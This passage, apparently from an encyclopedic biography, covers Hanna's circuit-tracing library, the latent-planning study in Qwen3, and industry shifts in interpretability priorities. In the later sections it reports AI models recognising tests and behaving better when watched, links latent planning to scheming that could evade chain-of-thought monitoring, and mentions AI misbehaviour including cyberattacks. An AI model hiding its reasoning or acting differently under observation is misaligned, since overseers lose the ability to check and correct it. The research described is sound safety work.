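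The graph also contains error nodes. A transcoder never predicts an MLP's output perfectly, so an error node holds the difference to make the totals match the real model. Nobody can interpret what an error node contains. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph may miss the important mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the circuit.

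Even a good graph is too dense to read at first, so the library prunes it by ranking nodes and edges by their total influence on the output. The default settings, listed on the *circuit-tracer* download page on PyPI, keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98%. The user then opens the graph in a browser, clicks on a feature to see the texts that activate it most, labels it and groups similar features into a "supernode". The user can also set any feature to a new value and see whether the output changes as expected from the labels.

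Hanna and Piotrowski put much of their effort into reducing the memory this requires. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they are used to explain, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Gemma 2 (2B) runs on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory, such as the free ones on Google Colab, and larger models need up to 40 GB. The paper reports support for models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. By spring 2026 the package page also listed GPT-OSS (20B) and versions of Gemma 3 up to 27B.

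Neuronpedia requires no code or hardware. Users type a prompt and get a graph for Gemma 2 (2B) or Qwen3 (4B), with labels written by a language model. Users had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint review.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library on an example from Anthropic's companion paper. To complete "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Hanna and colleagues traced the prompt in Gemma 2 (2B) with a CLT of 2.5 million features and found a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". With a matching prompt about Oakland, they found a group of "California" features.

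They then returned to the Dallas prompt and multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the position of "Dallas", while raising the California features to ten times their original value. They limited the change to layers 16 to 21.

| Rank | Next token before | Next token after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin (0.441) | Sacramento (0.303) |
| 2 | not (0.077) | San (0.112) |
| 3 | the (0.053) | Austin (0.087) |
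| 4 | Texas (0.041) | not (0.077) |
| 5 | Fort (0.036) | the (0.041) |

The model's answer changed to the capital of the new state, as expected if the later layers look up the capital of whichever state the features represent. It is less clear how much the model normally relies on this step, because the multipliers of −4 and 10 are far outside the usual range and, according to the joint review, the graph also contains shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

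A second demonstration used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). The graph had separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the values of the Spanish features by −2, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball.

Transcoders also revealed features like those in Hanna's study with Mueller. Llama 3.2 (1B) has features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing them alters how the model continues "Because the suspect changed the file".

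### Back to greater-than

These demonstrations mostly reproduced what Anthropic had already seen in other models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested CLTs on the known greater-than circuit in GPT-2, using its own code rather than circuit-tracer.

Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined the features with the most influence on the answer. Many were relevant, and finding them didn't require the laborious patching that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had needed in 2023. But the results were messier than theirs. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another affected the prediction only when the start year was between 6 and 14. A parity feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task, and also responded to text just before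 the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". Another feature promoted small numbers.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien had suggested that the MLPs might act as a lookup table, and the narrow features look like entries in one. This is weak support, because the transcoder itself may have produced the narrowness. Training rewards the transcoder for using few features at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues found that this can "shatter" a structure that is continuous in the model. For example, other researchers had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix when adding, but attribution graphs of addition showed only separate features for particular combinations of inputs.

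Goodfire also chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. Every attribution graph is limited to one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to combine several graphs into one account of a task.

### Neurons instead of transcoders

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic challenge in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asking whether circuit tracing needs transcoders at all. They built circuits from the activations of individual neurons inside the MLP, before the MLP mixes them together. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output of the whole MLP, which earlier comparisons had used and which had made neurons look like poor building blocks. Switching from integrated gradients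 to RelP, which also freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 (8B), about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the city, state and capital example. They found small sets of neurons that handled steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes, because they are already part of the model. However, the agreement test covers short, simple sentences and compares neurons with SAEs, not with transcoders. It also measures how few neurons a circuit needs, not how easy each one is to understand. Hanna and colleagues had already listed tracing through neurons as a possible addition to circuit-tracer.

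Labelling remains slow with either approach. *ADAG* (2026) addresses this with a pipeline that groups the parts of a graph and describes them automatically, and uses the neuron method in its experiments. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) had a vision-language model label CLT features and explain the resulting graphs to 18 computer science students. Even the novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, though the main results include no comparison group without the explanations.

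### Use of the library and the method

Many papers in 2026 used the method, but fewer clearly used Hanna and Piotrowski's code. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to models that also take images, but still relied on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted attribution graphs to image generators, where each graph explains one feature at one generation step rather than the whole image. Hanna and colleagues had pointed out that no one had used circuits to study systematically when a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) addressed that problem by building graphs for selected parts of the reasoning. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training CLTs, a step that circuit-tracer leaves out.

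The company BluelightAI used circuit-tracer with cross-layer transcoders it had trained for Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen also used the library to find the circuits in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether language models plan ahead.

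## Research on planning and the return to Amsterdam, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature controlled the rhyme and influenced the words before it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in open models of different sizes. Hanna did the work under the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

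### What counts as planning

Most earlier studies of planning used probes or similar methods. If a probe could predict a word from a model's activations well before the model wrote it, researchers took this as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen thought this evidence was too weak. A probe could predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but continuing that sequence takes no planning. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, as Hanna had found in the master's thesis.

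They proposed a causal definition instead. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later, with at least one other token in between.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce a context that suits the word.

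The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the difference. If removing an "Austin" representation at the word "Texas" stopped the model from naming Austin two tokens later, that would be forward planning. It would not be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a probing experiment by Dong and colleagues (2025). They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe of the activations at the prompt's last token could predict which of four common animals Llama 3 (8B) would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. This result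 doesn't rule out forward planning, because the choice may also depend on information at earlier tokens. There was little sign of backward planning either, since the words before the animal, such as "a small, curious", would suit almost any animal.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen began their experiments with sentences in which a short word has to agree with a later word. They wrote three sets of these sentences and tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on them, tracing circuits in those with up to 14 billion.

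| Choice | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Results for the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an"; the 14B model usually did |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | Models below 8B mostly failed; larger ones were always right |
| el / la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it |

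The a/an set had 353 descriptions that called for "a" and 105 that called for "an". Every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models never chose "an" when it was needed. The 4B model sometimes did, the 8B model did so more often, and the 14B model did so in more than 80% of cases.

The smaller models often had the information they needed. In the is/are task, they could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They lacked a way for the answer to affect the verb that came before it.

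Attribution graphs suggested how the 14B model does this. Features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". To test this across the whole set, Hanna and Ameisen identified planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly.

When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too, so they seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. When those two models missed an "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they got one right. Neither intervention had much effect on the "a" cases, where the model's default was already correct.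 Boosting the same number of random features didn't help.

A simpler explanation was that an "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, while another part of the model promotes both articles whenever one is due. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the other features, which blocked any effect that passed through those other features. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt performance as often as it helped. Much of the planning features' influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as the ones that promote "an".

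Hanna and Ameisen also addressed the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would leave nothing to plan. They replied that the same pattern appears in "there is 1 dog", and "is 1 dog" is much harder to see as a single word.

This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead and mainly in English. In Spanish, the models had few planning features, and changing them did little. Results were better in Chinese, where nouns take measure words that work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten sentences and checked whether the measure word changed to match. It did in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52.2% in the largest, though ten sentences is a very small set.

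### Rhyming couplets

To look for planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 (32B) write the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics, and each model then wrote the second lines. Using new first lines made it less likely that a model had memorised the couplet. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match.

The circuits they found in the larger models mostly become active late in the second line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through that second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. They caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring over features for its final sounds, which then made "laid" more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the line-ending features, all but the smallest model rhymed more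 than two tokens early. Some outputs rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The features for the final sounds were the most likely to represent a plan. To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features at the end of the first line and boosted the sound features from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen compared this with the normal rate of 60%. The comparison is a little generous, because they steered only couplets that the model could already rhyme, but the features clearly affected a word several tokens later.

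Backward planning would mean that the model also wrote the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. To test this, they removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It was equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line. When the model completed the steered lines without further steering, it still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling would, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

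A few of the 14B model's couplets showed hints of planning ahead. Some had features for a specific word, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features in unrelated stories, the model sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "She saw a cat in the night". But at best only 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the phrase to it.

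### Which models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models learn to plan one task at a time, and that forward planning develops before backward planning. A model has to learn a different way of preparing the context for each kind of plan, and may do this only after it has run out of easier ways to improve. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. Reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output, might encourage planning more.

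Other researchers have used different methods, and they disagree about which models plan. Maar, Paperno, McDougall and Nanda studied rhyming with probes instead of transcoders in *What's the Plan?*, which also appeared at ICLR 2026, and Ma and Rui (2026) took another approach. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of planning. Qwen3 (8B) and Qwen3 (14B) plan their couplets if any change in the words before the rhyme counts as planning, but they mostly don't under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires those words to suit the rhyme.

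The methods also have different limitations. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and a transcoder can miss features too. Either problem could hide some planning. Probes are easier to apply to many models because they don't need transcoders, but each new task needs new probes, and probes don't show the steps between a plan and the output. These findings don't settle what happens in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in only one model family, and in no model above 14 billion parameters.

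### Hanna's views and the Google fellowship

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning partly because of its connection to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals of its own. Researchers have caught models scheming in experiments by reading their written reasoning, but a model that could plan without writing anything down might escape this monitoring. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen3, but they argued that researchers should monitor the ability as models grow. They suggested that circuit tracing could eventually help explain actions such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. To do that, a researcher would trace back from a direction in activation space that represents the whole action, instead of from a single word.

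In October 2025, Hanna received a Google PhD Fellowship in natural language processing. In the proposal, written during the Anthropic fellowship, Hanna called the impact of mechanistic interpretability so far "modest". One reason was that many methods produced explanations that looked right but didn't reflect what happened inside the model. Causal methods were more reliable, but researchers usually had to design a new experiment for each question, which discouraged people outside the field from using them. Circuits offered a more general procedure. Hanna had already used them to study arithmetic, grammar and, in 2023 work with Chintam and colleagues, gender bias.

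The proposal set out to do the same for feature circuits, in three parts.

Few researchers can afford to train the auxiliary models needed to find feature circuits. Hanna planned to release trained auxiliary models, code for training more, and a library for finding the circuits, which became circuit-tracer. He and his colleagues also released transcoders for the five Qwen3 models in the planning study.

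**A benchmark.** Faithfulness is a poor test for feature circuits, because a small circuit can contain features that matter and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on its own. Researchers had instead checked their labels by changing individual features, with no standard way of doing so. Hanna proposed a benchmark with three kinds of test:

- Toy models would come with a known feature circuit, so that researchers could check whether a method finds it.
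- In small models, researchers would measure the true effect of ablating every feature and compare it with a method's estimates.
- In ordinary language models, they would change the features in a circuit and see whether the output changed as the labels predicted.

Hanna planned to connect the library to NNsight, an interpretability tool linked to a free computing cluster, so that researchers without powerful computers could use it. He also planned to put it on Neuronpedia for the general public, which happened in May 2025. He had earlier made a short video about circuits with Pezzelle, and he planned more teaching and public talks.

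### Changing priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

While Hanna was working on this agenda, two leading industry teams moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues. The team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe.

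Their experience with SAEs was part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs could rebuild a model's activations. Looking back, they felt they had learned little from these scores about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly didn't.

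They cited a study by Lindsey's team at Anthropic as an example of the work they wanted to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team showed that the original result was misleading without needing a full account of the model's mechanisms.

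Nanda and colleagues did not say that more ambitious research should stop. One reader replied that major scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science. Lindsey gave two main reasons. The first was that Claude and other systems had misbehaved in real settings, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators needed to know why. The second was that written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what models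 do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Solving a problem silently creates the same difficulty for anyone monitoring a model through its text as latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, though the two are different. On this point, Anthropic's new priorities are close to the concern behind the planning study. They are further from the proposal's emphasis on feature circuits, which belong to the team's former main approach.

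Hanna and Nanda's team also agree that an explanation needs to be tested even if it looks plausible. Hanna's benchmark would measure whether a circuit is correct, while Nanda's team wants to know whether a method helps with a practical safety problem. A circuit could be correct without helping with such a problem, but that matters less for Hanna's linguistic research, which aims to find out how a model processes a sentence.

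### Return to Amsterdam

Hanna's Anthropic fellowship ended in September 2025. That month, the journal *Computational Linguistics* published Hanna's study of formal and functional language abilities. In January 2026, Hanna visited Michael Hahn at Saarland University in Germany. Pezzelle's research group, the Mulini Lab, announced that Hanna would also visit Tal Linzen at New York University in February.

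In June 2026, the lab's website still listed Hanna as a PhD candidate. ELLIS gives 31 August 2026 as the end of the doctorate.
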